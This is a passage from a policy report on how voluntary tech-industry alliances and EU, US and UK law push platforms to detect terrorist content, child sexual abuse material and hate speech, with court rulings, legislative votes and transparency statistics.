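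An applicant first works with GIFCT's staff, who recommend changes where it falls short and alert it to any terrorist material they find on its platform. After a human rights review, GIFCT, its members and its Operating Board confirm the new member. According to GIFCT, six of the companies that worked with its staff made a public commitment to human rights in 2025, and three published their first transparency report. These changes are modest, but an applicant has to show its compliance before it gets anything in return.

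The Tech Coalition's admission of Wizz, a social app for teenagers and young adults, is a more substantial example. Wizz introduced better detection tools, began reporting to NCMEC and updated its safety standards in 2025. These changes allowed it to meet the coalition's membership criteria and join that year, according to the coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025*. Admission may well have been the incentive, or Wizz may have wanted the changes anyway and used the coalition's help to make them. Either way, the coalition had power only over companies that wanted to join.

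GIFCT's process also gives existing members a say over whether their competitors can join. TikTok announced in November 2025 that it had joined, more than eight years after GIFCT's launch. It had taken part in GIFCT's working groups on transparency and incident response, and TikTok's *Combatting extremism and radicalisation* (2025) presents membership as recognition of years of work. The announcement gives no reason for the timing. Meta and YouTube, two of GIFCT's founders, sat on the board that year, and both compete directly with TikTok in short videos and advertising. This doesn't show that rivalry delayed TikTok's admission, but a rejected applicant would have good reason to suspect that rivalry played a part in its rejection.

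A human rights assessment that GIFCT published in 2021 recommended opening its board to companies other than the four founders, and GIFCT's advisory committee agreed. The board changed its rules in 2024, according to GIFCT, and members elected Discord and Twitch to the board in December 2025. Five companies now have seats, which makes it less likely that one company could keep a rival out.

TikTok's experience also suggests that a large company loses little by staying outside GIFCT. In the first half of 2025, before it announced its membership, TikTok removed more than 6.5 million videos under its rules against violent and hateful organisations, and it says it found 98.9% of them before anyone reported them. Those figures do not show how much TikTok missed, but a company with systems on that scale could do a great deal without GIFCT's database. TikTok also already had a place in the working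 groups.

### Has any alliance expelled a member?

None of the nine alliances seems to have publicly expelled a member for breaking its rules, though one might have let a rule-breaker's membership lapse without announcing the reason. The best-known departure is X's from GIFCT in 2025, which GIFCT describes as X's own choice. X has not left every alliance. Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok commits to expanded child protection initiatives*, lists it among the 38 companies in Lantern that September, when TikTok's American business also joined. Lantern may be more useful to X because it provides leads from other companies' investigations, which X could not produce on its own.

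The threat of expulsion might influence members even without any expulsions, but the eight inactive companies in Lantern make that unlikely, at least for the duty to contribute. Responsible Care expelled no members either, and its members polluted no less than comparable firms.

The biggest obstacle to expelling a member is that exclusion can harm the people the alliance exists to protect. If the Tech Coalition cut off a careless platform, for example, the platform would stop receiving warnings about men who were approaching children on it. An alliance also loses the fees and information of any company it expels, and competition law can make collective penalties risky.

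The threat is also weakest against the largest members, because the others depend on them. Lantern runs on ThreatExchange, which Meta developed and provides to the coalition for free. Removing one of the inactive companies would deprive it of signals it may not be using yet, but if the coalition removed Meta, the remaining companies would lose a major source of signals and might have to find another system for the exchange.

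## Why scanning stayed voluntary: constitutional and privacy law

Neither the United States nor the European Union has ordered every company to scan for CSAM, though such an order could help an alliance that would lose too much by expelling its largest members. The reasons are legal as well as political. In the US, an order to scan could help offenders, because courts might exclude the evidence it produced. In the EU, companies need a special exception from privacy law even to scan private messages voluntarily.

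### The private-search rule

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and police normally need a warrant to read someone's letters or email. The amendment does not bind private parties. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), staff at a courier company opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents needed no warrant to look again at what the staff had already seen. Under this private-search rule, the government may repeat a private search without a warrant but may not take it further.

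Prosecutions that begin with a company's scan depend on the rule. If Google scans for its own reasons, finds an illegal image and reports it, a prosecutor can use the image. The rule does not apply when a company searches on the government's behalf. To decide this, courts mainly ask whether the government compelled or encouraged the search and whether the company had its own reasons for it. Defendants have argued that AOL, an email provider that scanned attachments, was a government agent. Federal appeals courts rejected the argument in 2010 and 2013, partly because no law required AOL to scan.

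Congress therefore limited the reporting duty in 18 U.S.C. 2258A to apparent CSAM that providers know of. They must report it to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible, but the section states that nothing in it requires them to monitor their users or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for offences. Since 2024, a large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that.

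This gives companies an odd incentive not to scan, because a company that scans will find material it must then report and preserve, while one that never looks has almost no obligations. The duty to report is specific and companies can be penalized for breaching it, but outsiders can hardly check what a company knew.

### *United States v. Ackerman*

Even voluntary scanning can cause constitutional problems. AOL's filter compared the hashes of email attachments with those of known CSAM and matched one of four images in an email from a customer, Walter Ackerman. AOL blocked the email, closed his account and sent NCMEC the email with all four attachments. An NCMEC analyst opened it, looked at all four images and alerted the police. Ackerman argued that NCMEC had searched his email without a warrant.

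In 2016 the federal appeals court in Denver agreed that this was a government search. Judge Neil Gorsuch, who now sits on the Supreme Court, wrote that NCMEC was a governmental entity because federal statutes gave it law enforcement duties and powers that private citizens lack, such as knowingly receiving and keeping CSAM, which would be a crime for almost anyone else. He added that even if NCMEC were private, it had acted as the government's agent. The analyst had also gone further than AOL, whose software had matched one image without anyone opening the email. The conviction survived because the courts later accepted that NCMEC had acted in good faith.

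Appeals courts have since disagreed on the narrower question of whether police need a warrant to open only the file that the software matched. Courts in 2018 and 2020 ruled that they don't, reasoning that a hash match leaves little to discover. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled the other way in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), because nobody at Google had looked at the defendant's images before a government agent did. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took a similar view in 2024 but admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. Police can usually get a warrant when they need one, so these rulings delay investigations more than they prevent prosecutions.

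### Would a mandate endanger prosecutions?

If Congress ordered email providers to scan, the problem would be bigger, because a court could treat AOL's filter itself as a government search of every customer's mail, made without a warrant or suspicion of anyone. A defendant could then ask the court to exclude the matched image and any evidence police found by relying on it, such as a collection on a home computer.

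The main precedent is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), on federal rules that required railways to test staff for drugs and alcohol after accidents. The Supreme Court treated these tests as government searches. It did the same for tests that the rules only permitted, because the government had removed legal obstacles to them and made clear that it wanted the results. Strong official encouragement can therefore be enough to make a private company's search count as a government search. A defence lawyer could cite ministers' pressure on companies, including the Voluntary Principles that the United States helped to write, but principles that any company may ignore would be weak evidence of compulsion.

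Supporters of a mandate can also cite *Skinner*, since the Court went on to uphold the tests. It reasoned that railway safety was a special need, separate from ordinary policing, that justified searches without warrants. CSAM scanning fits this reasoning poorly because its results go to the police. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Court rejected a public hospital's programme of testing pregnant patients for cocaine because its immediate purpose was to produce evidence for law enforcement. Congress could order companies to block images without reporting them, but it would also have to change the reporting law, and investigators would lose the leads those reports provide.

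A mandate to scan only for known images is easier to defend. The agents in *Jacobsen* also ran a chemical test on the powder, and the Court held that this was not a search because the test could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine, a fact in which nobody has a legitimate privacy interest. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) it reasoned similarly about a drug-sniffing dog at a traffic stop. A match against a list of verified CSAM arguably reveals just as little. But a dog sniffs the air around a car, whereas scanning software has to process the contents of every message, and perceptual hashes sometimes match innocent pictures. The argument fails for software that looks for new images or grooming, which has to assess lawful pictures and conversations.

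The danger to prosecutions is probably smaller than opponents of a mandate suggest, at least at first. Under *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), courts can admit evidence that officers gathered in reasonable reliance on a statute, even if a court later strikes the statute down. A failed mandate might therefore mean years of litigation rather than mass acquittals. Even so, a mandate would put in question the evidence from the few companies that already send most of NCMEC's reports, in exchange for an uncertain gain from companies that do little or nothing. A narrow mandate could survive, but leaving scanning voluntary is a reasonable choice for a legislature that cares about convictions.

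### Why Europe needed an exception

European law raises a different obstacle. The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of communications and of related data, such as who contacted whom. It originally covered telephone companies but not messaging apps or webmail, so these services had to satisfy only the general data protection rules when they scanned private messages. On 21 December 2020, a new telecoms law brought messaging, webmail and internet calls within the directive. Member states could pass their own exceptions for fighting crime, but not all did. The EU adopted a temporary exception in July 2021 and later extended it to 3 April 2026, according to the law that replaced it, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026).

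The exception permits scanning but does not require it. A company that relies on it must use the least intrusive technology available, consult a data protection authority beforehand, tell users, handle complaints and publish a yearly report. A person must confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it. These duties apply only to companies that choose to scan.

The outside check on them has been weak in practice. Only Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, filed reports for 2023 and 2024. According to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), none used the standard form because, they said, it had arrived too late, and their figures are not necessarily comparable.

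### The gap of 2020–21

For about seven months after the rules changed, no exception was in place. Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Roblox and Yubo said they would keep scanning. Facebook switched off some of its detection tools in Europe, according to Equality Now's *The European Union must show leadership* (2021). Facebook's choice mattered far more than the others', judging by the Commission's later figures. In 2023, Facebook's parent company, Meta, found 3.6 million items of CSAM involving EU users, while the company that found the next most, Microsoft, found about 9,000.

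Campaigners often say that reports of child sexual exploitation fell by 58% in 18 weeks. The figure comes from NCMEC (2022), which compared companies' reports about the EU before and after 21 December 2020. The fall was already 46% after three weeks and 51% after six. NCMEC believed that the legal change was responsible but acknowledged that many factors can affect the data. Others have since described the finding differently. IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety* dates the fall to 2020, although nearly all of the 18 weeks were in 2021. It also attributes the reports to "EU-based services", but they concerned exploitation in the EU, wherever the company that sent them was based.

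A figure of 47% also circulates, and it is correct for a different comparison. The number of reports that NCMEC made available to EU countries fell by 47%, from 1,046,350 in 2020 to 555,831 in 2021. The number of images, videos and other files in those reports fell by 58% over the same year. Thorn's *A new child safety gap in Europe* (2026) cites this 58% figure, which matches the other 58% figure by coincidence.

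Worldwide reports rose by 35% in 2021, so a general decline cannot explain the fall. The EU's share of all reports, a better guide than the raw numbers, dropped sharply in the year of the gap and returned almost exactly to its old level the following year.

| Year | Reports worldwide | Reports concerning the EU | EU share | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 21.8 million | 1,046,350 | 4.8% | Not needed until 21 December |
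| 2021 | 29.4 million | 555,831 | 1.9% | Absent for about seven months |
| 2022 | 31.9 million | 1,503,431 | 4.7% | In force |
| 2023 | 35.9 million | 1,343,857 | 3.7% | In force |
| 2024 | 19.9 million | 950,817 | 4.8% | In force |

The figures from 2022 onwards count each report once, even if NCMEC sent it to several countries, so they may not be fully comparable with earlier figures. The rebound is still good evidence that the legal gap reduced reporting, but it is much weaker evidence of how other companies would react, because one firm could account for almost all of the change.

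### The gap of 2026

In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the exception by two years. Parliament voted 458 to 103 for an extension only until August 2027 and wanted narrower rules, according to its *Child sexual abuse online*. Thorn, an American charity that develops detection software, says Parliament would have limited detection to known images, while the Commission and national governments wanted to keep detecting new material and grooming. The talks failed. On 26 March 2026 Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, according to its *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, and the exception expired on 3 April.

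PPC Land, a trade publication, reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said in a joint statement the next day that they would continue scanning. Their legal position was weak. In the preamble to the 2026 law, EU legislators wrote that without an exception companies can no longer rely on general data protection rules to scan messages. The IWF argues that nothing explicitly prohibits scanning without the exception, so companies face uncertainty rather than a ban. Thorn expected the gap to last a year or more, but it lasted 17 weeks. The new exception took effect on 31 July and applies until 3 April 2028.

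No equivalent of NCMEC's 18-week comparison seems to exist for April to July 2026. *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* shows that NCMEC publishes some of its data by half-year, but a total for January to June would combine three months with the exception and three without. If Meta kept its word, the fall in reports should be much smaller than in 2021.

The EPP Group, the centre-right group in Parliament that pushed for the exception's return, claimed that authorities missed as many as 55,000 reports a day. This cannot be right for the EU, which was the subject of about 2,600 reports a day in 2024. The group may have used the global figure, since NCMEC's worldwide total that year averaged roughly 54,000 a day. The claim could also be true only if every company had stopped scanning.

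### How a minority carried the July vote

After Parliament's rejection in March, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, sent the proposal back for a second reading. At this stage, the Council's text stands unless an absolute majority of all members of Parliament, then 360, votes to reject or amend it. On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject it, 46 short of that majority, while 276 voted against rejecting it and 17 abstained, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026).

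A further 112 members did not vote, which had the same effect as voting for the Council's text. *The "Chat Control 1.0" saga* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues that the EPP Group exploited this by using an urgent procedure to skip the civil liberties committee and hold the vote at the last session before the summer break, when many members are away. The complaint about timing is fair, but the absolute majority is the ordinary requirement at second reading, and opponents could have met it if more of them had turned up.

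Two amendments did reach 360 votes, and they excluded messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". Members then voted 286 to 276 against rejecting the amended text, whereas the text the Council had sent had more opponents than supporters. Governments approved the amended law on 23 July, with only Hungary opposed, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026).

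Three amendments to narrow the exception further came close to passing, each winning a majority of those voting but falling short of the same threshold. The vote was 345 to 237 for banning scanning for unknown images, 346 to 254 for banning scanning for grooming, and 322 to 255 for allowing scanning only of particular suspects.

### The dispute over private messages

Child protection groups argue that each report can lead police to a child whom nobody else has noticed. The IWF points out that a hash list contains an image only because somebody found it when it was new, so a ban on looking for unknown material would gradually make the lists less useful. Abuse is also most likely to be continuing in cases that involve new images or grooming. NCMEC's grooming reports about the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024, although some of the increase may reflect better detection or new US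 reporting duties. AI makes the problem harder because a newly generated image matches nothing on a list. The IWF assessed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, according to its *EU failure on temporary derogation puts children at risk* (2026).

EDRi and other opponents of the exception object to searching everyone's messages without suspicion. Legislators accepted part of this argument in the law itself, acknowledging that even voluntary scanning interferes with all users' privacy and needs a legal justification. Confidentiality also protects children, for example when a victim writes to a lawyer or a trusted adult. Microsoft processed more than 11.7 billion items worldwide in 2023 and identified about 32,000 as CSAM, or roughly one in 365,000. Privacy advocates will object that so many private files were checked for each discovery, while child protection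 workers will point out how rarely the software flags anyone's files.

How often it disturbs the wrong person is hard to say, because companies count errors differently.

| Company | Error rate, 2023 | Error rate, 2024 | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Hash matches that a reviewer did not confirm as CSAM |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored after an appeal, out of all items it acted on |
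| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Cases flagged as new CSAM or grooming on which moderators took no action |

Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a rate, though it reversed decisions on 34 items. Meta's rate is probably too low, since it leaves out anyone who was wrongly flagged and did not appeal. Google's is more informative because people checked the matches, but it covers fewer than 2,000 files a year. Yubo's shows how much less reliable software is at judging unfamiliar pictures and conversations. Human review should prevent most of these errors from reaching the police, but it means a moderator reads an innocent person's private messages.

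Police figures are also inconclusive. Switzerland's federal police said that just under 10% of about 9,000 reports were criminally relevant. NCMEC then examined the 2020 reports and estimated that at least 63% of those with images contained graphic CSAM. The two figures measure somewhat different things, since a report can contain an illegal image without giving police anyone to prosecute. Austria received 18,276 reports in 2024 and identified six children from NCMEC's reports. Finland received 13,954 and counted 1,045 identified child victims. Countries evidently count differently, and a report that identifies no child can still lead to an arrest or stop an image from spreading.

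The evidence for matching known images is much stronger than the evidence for scanning for grooming. Known-image matching has low error rates where people have checked, and a match reveals little about an innocent user. Grooming detection might help more children in immediate danger, but the only published error rate comes from one small company. Requiring every company to measure errors the same way would do more to resolve the dispute than either side's current figures.

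Encryption may soon affect scanning more than the exception does. Reports about the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell 59%, from 831,700 in 2023 to 344,200 in 2024, although scanning was legal throughout. NCMEC attributes the worldwide decline partly to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped detection. The IWF wants companies to check images on the user's device before encryption, but the July amendment appears to put this outside the exception, because its exclusion covers messages to which encryption "will be" applied. France voted for the law but called the wording "very broad" in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). A company that encrypts its messages can therefore stop scanning without breaking any commitment that an alliance or the EU could enforce.

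## The threat of legislation: the EU Internet Forum and the EU codes

A company that is legally free to stop scanning might still continue if stopping would lead to a law it dislikes more than scanning. A government can create this incentive by credibly threatening to legislate unless companies act voluntarily. The European Commission has used such threats to press companies to act on terrorist content, hate speech, disinformation and CSAM, with very different results.

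Suppose a law would cost each of five companies €20 million a year, and voluntary measures would cost each €2 million. If all five act, the chance of a law falls from 60% to 20%. Each company then faces an average cost of €6 million (€2 million plus 20% of €20 million), compared with €12 million if nobody acts. But a single company that drops out might raise the chance of a law by only 8 percentage points. That costs it €1.6 million on average and saves it €2 million, so it does better by leaving the work to the others. Officials can reduce this temptation by publicly naming the companies that lag behind.

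The incentive disappears if ministers intend to legislate regardless of how companies behave, or if companies conclude that no law is coming.

### Terrorist content: from requests to orders

The EU Internet Forum has brought ministers and technology companies together since December 2015. At first it relied on requests that companies could refuse. Europol, the EU's police agency, looked for terrorist propaganda and sent companies notices, called referrals, asking them to check the material against their own rules. At a Forum meeting in 2016, companies also announced the hash database that GIFCT now runs.

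In June 2017 the EU's heads of government said they expected companies to set up an industry forum and develop tools to detect terrorist content, and that legislation should follow if necessary. Three days later, four companies announced GIFCT. They must already have been planning it, so the leaders' statement did not cause it, but they knew that governments were considering a law. In March 2018 the Commission recommended that companies remove terrorist content within an hour of a referral. Six months later it proposed a regulation.

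According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)64* (2024), the Commission later explained that voluntary measures had made terrorist content less available, but that few hosting companies had adopted them and procedures differed between countries. The threat of legislation had worked mainly on companies that ministers could name and invite to Brussels. Many file-sharing sites had made no promises and had little reputation to lose.

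Regulation 2021/784 was the EU's first instrument with binding rules for hosting companies on moderating illegal content, according to Albus in *Eyes Shut, Fingers Crossed*. Legislators adopted it in April 2021, and it has applied since 7 June 2022. A national authority can order a company to remove terrorist content, and the company then has one hour to delete it or block it throughout the EU. Before an authority sends a company its first order, it must normally give the company at least 12 hours' notice of the procedure. A company that systematically or persistently misses the deadline can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. An authority can also find that a company is "exposed" to terrorist content, for example after two final removal orders in a year, and require it to take further measures, but it cannot insist on automated tools.

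Spain issued the first orders on 24 April 2023, for a document on Telegram and a video on the Internet Archive, and both disappeared within the hour. By the end of that year six countries had issued at least 349 orders. Germany issued 249 of them, mostly to Telegram, after Hamas attacked Israel in October. Some orders went to companies that had not acted on referrals about the same propaganda, and those companies then blocked it in the EU. This is unusually direct evidence of enforcement power, because the companies had already had the chance to act voluntarily. Some may have overlooked the referrals, but the orders still changed what they did.

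The Commission published its latest evaluation at the end of November 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026), member states issued more than 3,400 removal orders between July 2023 and October 2026, and companies had taken the content down in 92% of cases as of April 2025. The 92% figure doesn't measure how many companies met the one-hour deadline.

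Authorities also sent almost 190,000 referrals in that period, or about 56 for every order, so most of the work still depends on voluntary cooperation. The regulation has no specific rules on referrals, but the Commission was told that companies had become more responsive to them since the regulation took effect. Referrals are probably more persuasive when the sender can follow them with an order.

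Countries use the power unevenly. In Ireland, where many American platforms have their European headquarters, the police are responsible for removal orders and issued their first in 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*. Companies outside the EU are harder to reach. The regulation requires them to appoint a legal representative in the EU, but national authorities reported that some had not done so. The Commission has reminded companies of this duty at meetings of the EU Internet Forum, which continues alongside the law.

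### Hate speech: eight rounds of test notices

In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed a code of conduct with the Commission. They promised to review most valid notices of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and remove posts where necessary. The code set no penalty, but outside organisations around the EU check how the companies respond. For several weeks in each monitoring round, these organisations report posts they consider illegal, then record how quickly each company responds and whether it removes the posts. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* describes these groups as an increasingly important third party, although the Commission and the companies had drafted the code without them.

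| Results published | Notices | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 600 | 40% | 28.2% |
| June 2017 | 2,575 | 51.4% | 59.1% |
| January 2018 | 2,982 | 81.7% | 70.0% |
| Early 2019 | 4,392 | 88.9% | 71.7% |
| June 2020 | 4,364 | 90.4% | 71.0% |
| October 2021 | 4,543 | 81.0% | 62.5% |
| November 2022 | 3,634 | 64.4% | 63.6% |
| April 2026 (revised code) | 3,356 | 57.7% | 60.6% |

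The share of posts removed rose from 28% to 70% in little more than a year, while the companies faced the possibility of legislation. After the first monitoring round, Věra Jourová, the EU's justice commissioner, warned them to act quickly if they wanted to show that an approach without legislation could work. In June 2017 Germany passed a law that required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours, with fines of up to €50 million. Part of the rise was probably due to the small size of the first round and to organisations getting better at reporting.

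In December 2020 the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA), a general law on online platforms. In the next round companies removed 62.5% of the posts, down from 71%. By then they could expect a law however well they did, so the drop fits the idea that a threat stops working once a government carries it out. The evidence is far from conclusive, because the organisations, countries and platforms taking part varied between rounds and the pandemic had disrupted moderation. Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter cannot explain the drop, because it came after the 2022 round.

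A removal rate is also an imperfect measure of compliance, because the organisations decide which posts to report and a company may be right to leave some of them up. In the latest round, in November and December 2025, only Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube received relevant notices. According to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026), all except X considered a significant share of the notices wrong or open to dispute, and many of the errors came from organisations using the wrong reporting channel.

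Szczepanski's *Online Hate Moderation* (2026) treats the new figures as a slight decline since 2022, but the Commission says the method has changed too much for that comparison. The figures do show that the main commitment is lenient. Companies promise to review at least half of the notices within 24 hours, so the 57.7% reported for all the platforms together (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct*, 2026) is enough to meet it, although companies reviewed 90% in 2020.

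The Commission and the national regulators recognised the revised code under the DSA on 20 January 2025. It has 12 signatories, including X.

### Disinformation and X's departure

It is harder for the EU to threaten companies over disinformation, because most false statements are legal and the EU was never likely to order their removal. In October 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and advertising trade bodies signed a code of practice that dealt mostly with matters other than removing false statements, such as the transparency of political advertising and action against fake accounts. In 2020 the Commission found that signatories were applying the code inconsistently and that nobody could measure the results independently. A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 more detailed measures. Signatories could choose which commitments to accept.

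Twitter left the code in May 2023. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the DSA, responded that it could run but couldn't hide, because the Act's duties for the largest platforms would apply from that August. Leaving the code brought no penalty. In December 2025, however, the Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million under the DSA for misleading verification badges, a deficient advertising archive and restrictions on researchers' access to data. The code also covers advertising transparency and researchers' access, so leaving it did not free X from legal duties on those subjects.

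The Commission and national regulators recognised the disinformation code in February 2025, with effect from 1 July. Some companies had reduced their promises before the code gained legal weight. In January, for example, Google told the Commission that it would not adopt the code's fact-checking commitments. Political pressure from Washington may have mattered as much as the change in legal status, since Meta was ending its US fact-checking programme at the same time.

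The companies' later risk reports to the EU showed a similar retreat. Bernard (2025), in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, compared them with the previous year's. LinkedIn had deleted a statement about working with outside groups through the two codes, and Google no longer used the words "misinformation" or "disinformation" in the parts he reviewed. X, however, mentioned its participation in the hate speech code. Bernard cautions that a company may omit something merely for brevity.

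Signatories also report under the code itself. In its *Report March 2026* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit organisation that wants governments and companies to cut off funding for disinformation, listed its work during 2025. It had studied information manipulation campaigns in Germany, and hate speech and climate disinformation in Canada, and shared the findings with policymakers. The report includes no estimate of whether disinformation spread less as a result.

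### The legal weight of a recognised code

A code remains voluntary after it is recognised under Article 45 of the DSA. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, but not merely for breaking a commitment in the code or leaving it.

The connection between the two matters most for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. If such a company has signed a recognised code, independent auditors must check every year whether it is keeping its commitments, and the company must respond publicly to their criticisms. The Commission also uses the code as a benchmark to judge whether the company's measures against those risks are adequate.

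| Company | Effect of the recognised code | Duties it has anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Very large platform that signed, such as TikTok on hate speech | Yearly audit of its commitments; benchmark for its measures against risk | All of the DSA's duties, including those on systemic risk |
| Very large platform that left, such as X on disinformation | No audit of the commitments it gave up; the Commission may still ask how it deals with the same risks | The same |
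| Very large platform that never joined | As for one that left | The same |
| Smaller platform that signed, such as Twitch on hate speech | The code's own monitoring, with no compulsory audit under the DSA | General duties, such as handling notices and complaints |
| Smaller platform that never joined | None | The same general duties, with exemptions for the smallest firms |

A company that left a code has the same legal duties as one that never joined, but it may find it harder to argue that a measure is impractical if it once promised to take it. Under the DSA's preamble, the Commission may consider a platform's unexplained refusal to take part in a code when deciding whether the platform has broken the Act, but joining a code is not proof of compliance. Large platforms therefore have a moderate incentive to sign, and a stronger one to accept only the commitments they already meet.

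Recognised codes come much closer to passing the three tests than the original ones. Some commitments are specific, outsiders check them, and a failure to meet them can count against a company in a case that ends in a fine. But a broken commitment alone is not enough for a fine, because the Commission must still prove that the company broke the DSA. On 4 December 2026 the Commission began gathering evidence for an evaluation of the DSA that includes its codes of conduct, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

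### Citron's objection

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, argued in *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep* (2018) that getting companies to act by threatening legislation can itself be a problem. European officials threatened to legislate, and companies changed their rules on hate speech and extremism to avoid it. This let officials influence what people could say without passing a law that a parliament could debate or a court could review. Companies usually apply their rules worldwide, so a European demand could lead them to remove a post in a country where it was legal.

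Citron expected the restrictions to spread, a process she called censorship creep. Terms such as "extremist" are vague, and a company that fears a new law has little reason to defend a borderline post. Officials could press for the removal of political dissent or news about terrorism. She recommended clear definitions, close scrutiny of government requests, detailed public reporting and an ombudsman to oversee the process.

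One reply is that governments eventually legislated, and the laws gave users rights that informal pressure had not. The terrorist content regulation protects material published for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes. Companies and users can challenge a removal order in the courts of the country that issued it, according to *Regulating online terrorist content*. The DSA goes further by requiring platforms to give reasons when they remove a post under their own rules. Most platforms must also hear complaints and take part in out-of-court dispute settlement.

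These rights have been less useful in practice. By the end of 2023 no company had challenged a removal order in court, and nobody had asked a second country's authority to review one. The orders may all have been justified, but FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, found practical obstacles to using the remedies and limited incentives to try. It also found that moderation by authorities and platforms can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often receives less scrutiny.

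Enforcing the right to complain has also taken years. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and made the company's promises to improve its systems binding on 30 November 2026. Facebook and Instagram users will be able to reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and Meta must make it easier to challenge its moderation decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Breaking these commitments can lead directly to a fine, unlike breaking a promise in a code.

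Citron's argument is still strongest for referrals. When a company removes a post after a referral, the user can complain to the company but has no order from the authority to challenge in court. The legislation therefore addresses her objection well for the 3,400 removal orders but only partly for the 190,000 referrals.

### Child sexual abuse: a threat that weakened

In May 2022 the Commission proposed a regulation that would let authorities order a service to search for CSAM and grooming, even in end-to-end encrypted messages. Supporters saw it as a way to hold voluntary scanning to a proper standard. In ECPAT's 2023 letter *We support the draft Regulation to prevent and combat child sexual abuse*, charities and academics complained that too many companies did nothing, and that those that scanned faced few legal transparency requirements and had no duty to make their reports more accurate.

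The threat weakened as the negotiations went on. In November 2023 Parliament insisted that detection orders be a targeted, time-limited last resort with a judge's approval, and excluded encrypted messages. The Council did not agree its own position until November 2025, and that position contained no mandatory detection orders, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. The governments instead wanted to make the temporary exception for voluntary scanning permanent. Under a paper by the Council of the EU (2025), such scanning would count as a measure that reduces a service's risk, which gives companies some reason to do it. Companies offering high-risk services might have to help develop detection technology, but they would not have to scan.

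Companies had little reason to fear the original proposal by then. Meta began encrypting Messenger chats by default in December 2023, while the proposal was still pending. The voluntary scanners listed in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, December 2026) were the same five companies that had filed reports for 2023 and 2024 under the temporary exception.

Talks between Parliament, the Council and the Commission began in December 2025. A sixth round, at the end of September 2026, failed to settle the question of private messages, according to Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026). Parliament's negotiators want to compel companies to scan, but only for known material and only when a judge has approved a search of particular users. The Council would allow companies to scan in many more cases. At least nine governments want companies to be able to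 look for new images and grooming as well, according to a German diplomatic cable summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

Both sides give reasons for not giving way. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, that courts would strike down any text allowing mass surveillance. The German bar association argues that searching without suspicion doesn't become lawful just because companies do it voluntarily. The IWF, by contrast, warned that children's safety was at risk unless negotiators agreed without delay, according to O’Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*.

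Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of 2026, hoped to finish the talks on 8 December. Its latest proposal, which leaked a week earlier, would remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, although the three institutions had provisionally agreed to exclude such messages. Negotiators were also discussing a package that would combine voluntary scanning with broader detection orders, so compulsion could still return. If the talks fail, the temporary exception continues until 3 April 2028, and companies remain free not to scan.

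## Duties in statute: Britain, Australia and the United States

Britain has gone further than the EU. Since 17 March 2025, its Online Safety Act 2023 has required services on which people share posts, pictures or files to take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering illegal material, and to take it down swiftly. The Act does not specify which measures. Section 41 requires Ofcom to write codes of measures that companies can take, according to the UK government's *Explanatory memorandum draft amendments to the illegal content codes of practice*. Ofcom's first codes, in March 2025, recommended hash matching for known CSAM. The Act does not let the codes recommend this for private messages, so Britain has avoided much of the dispute that is holding up the EU's regulation.

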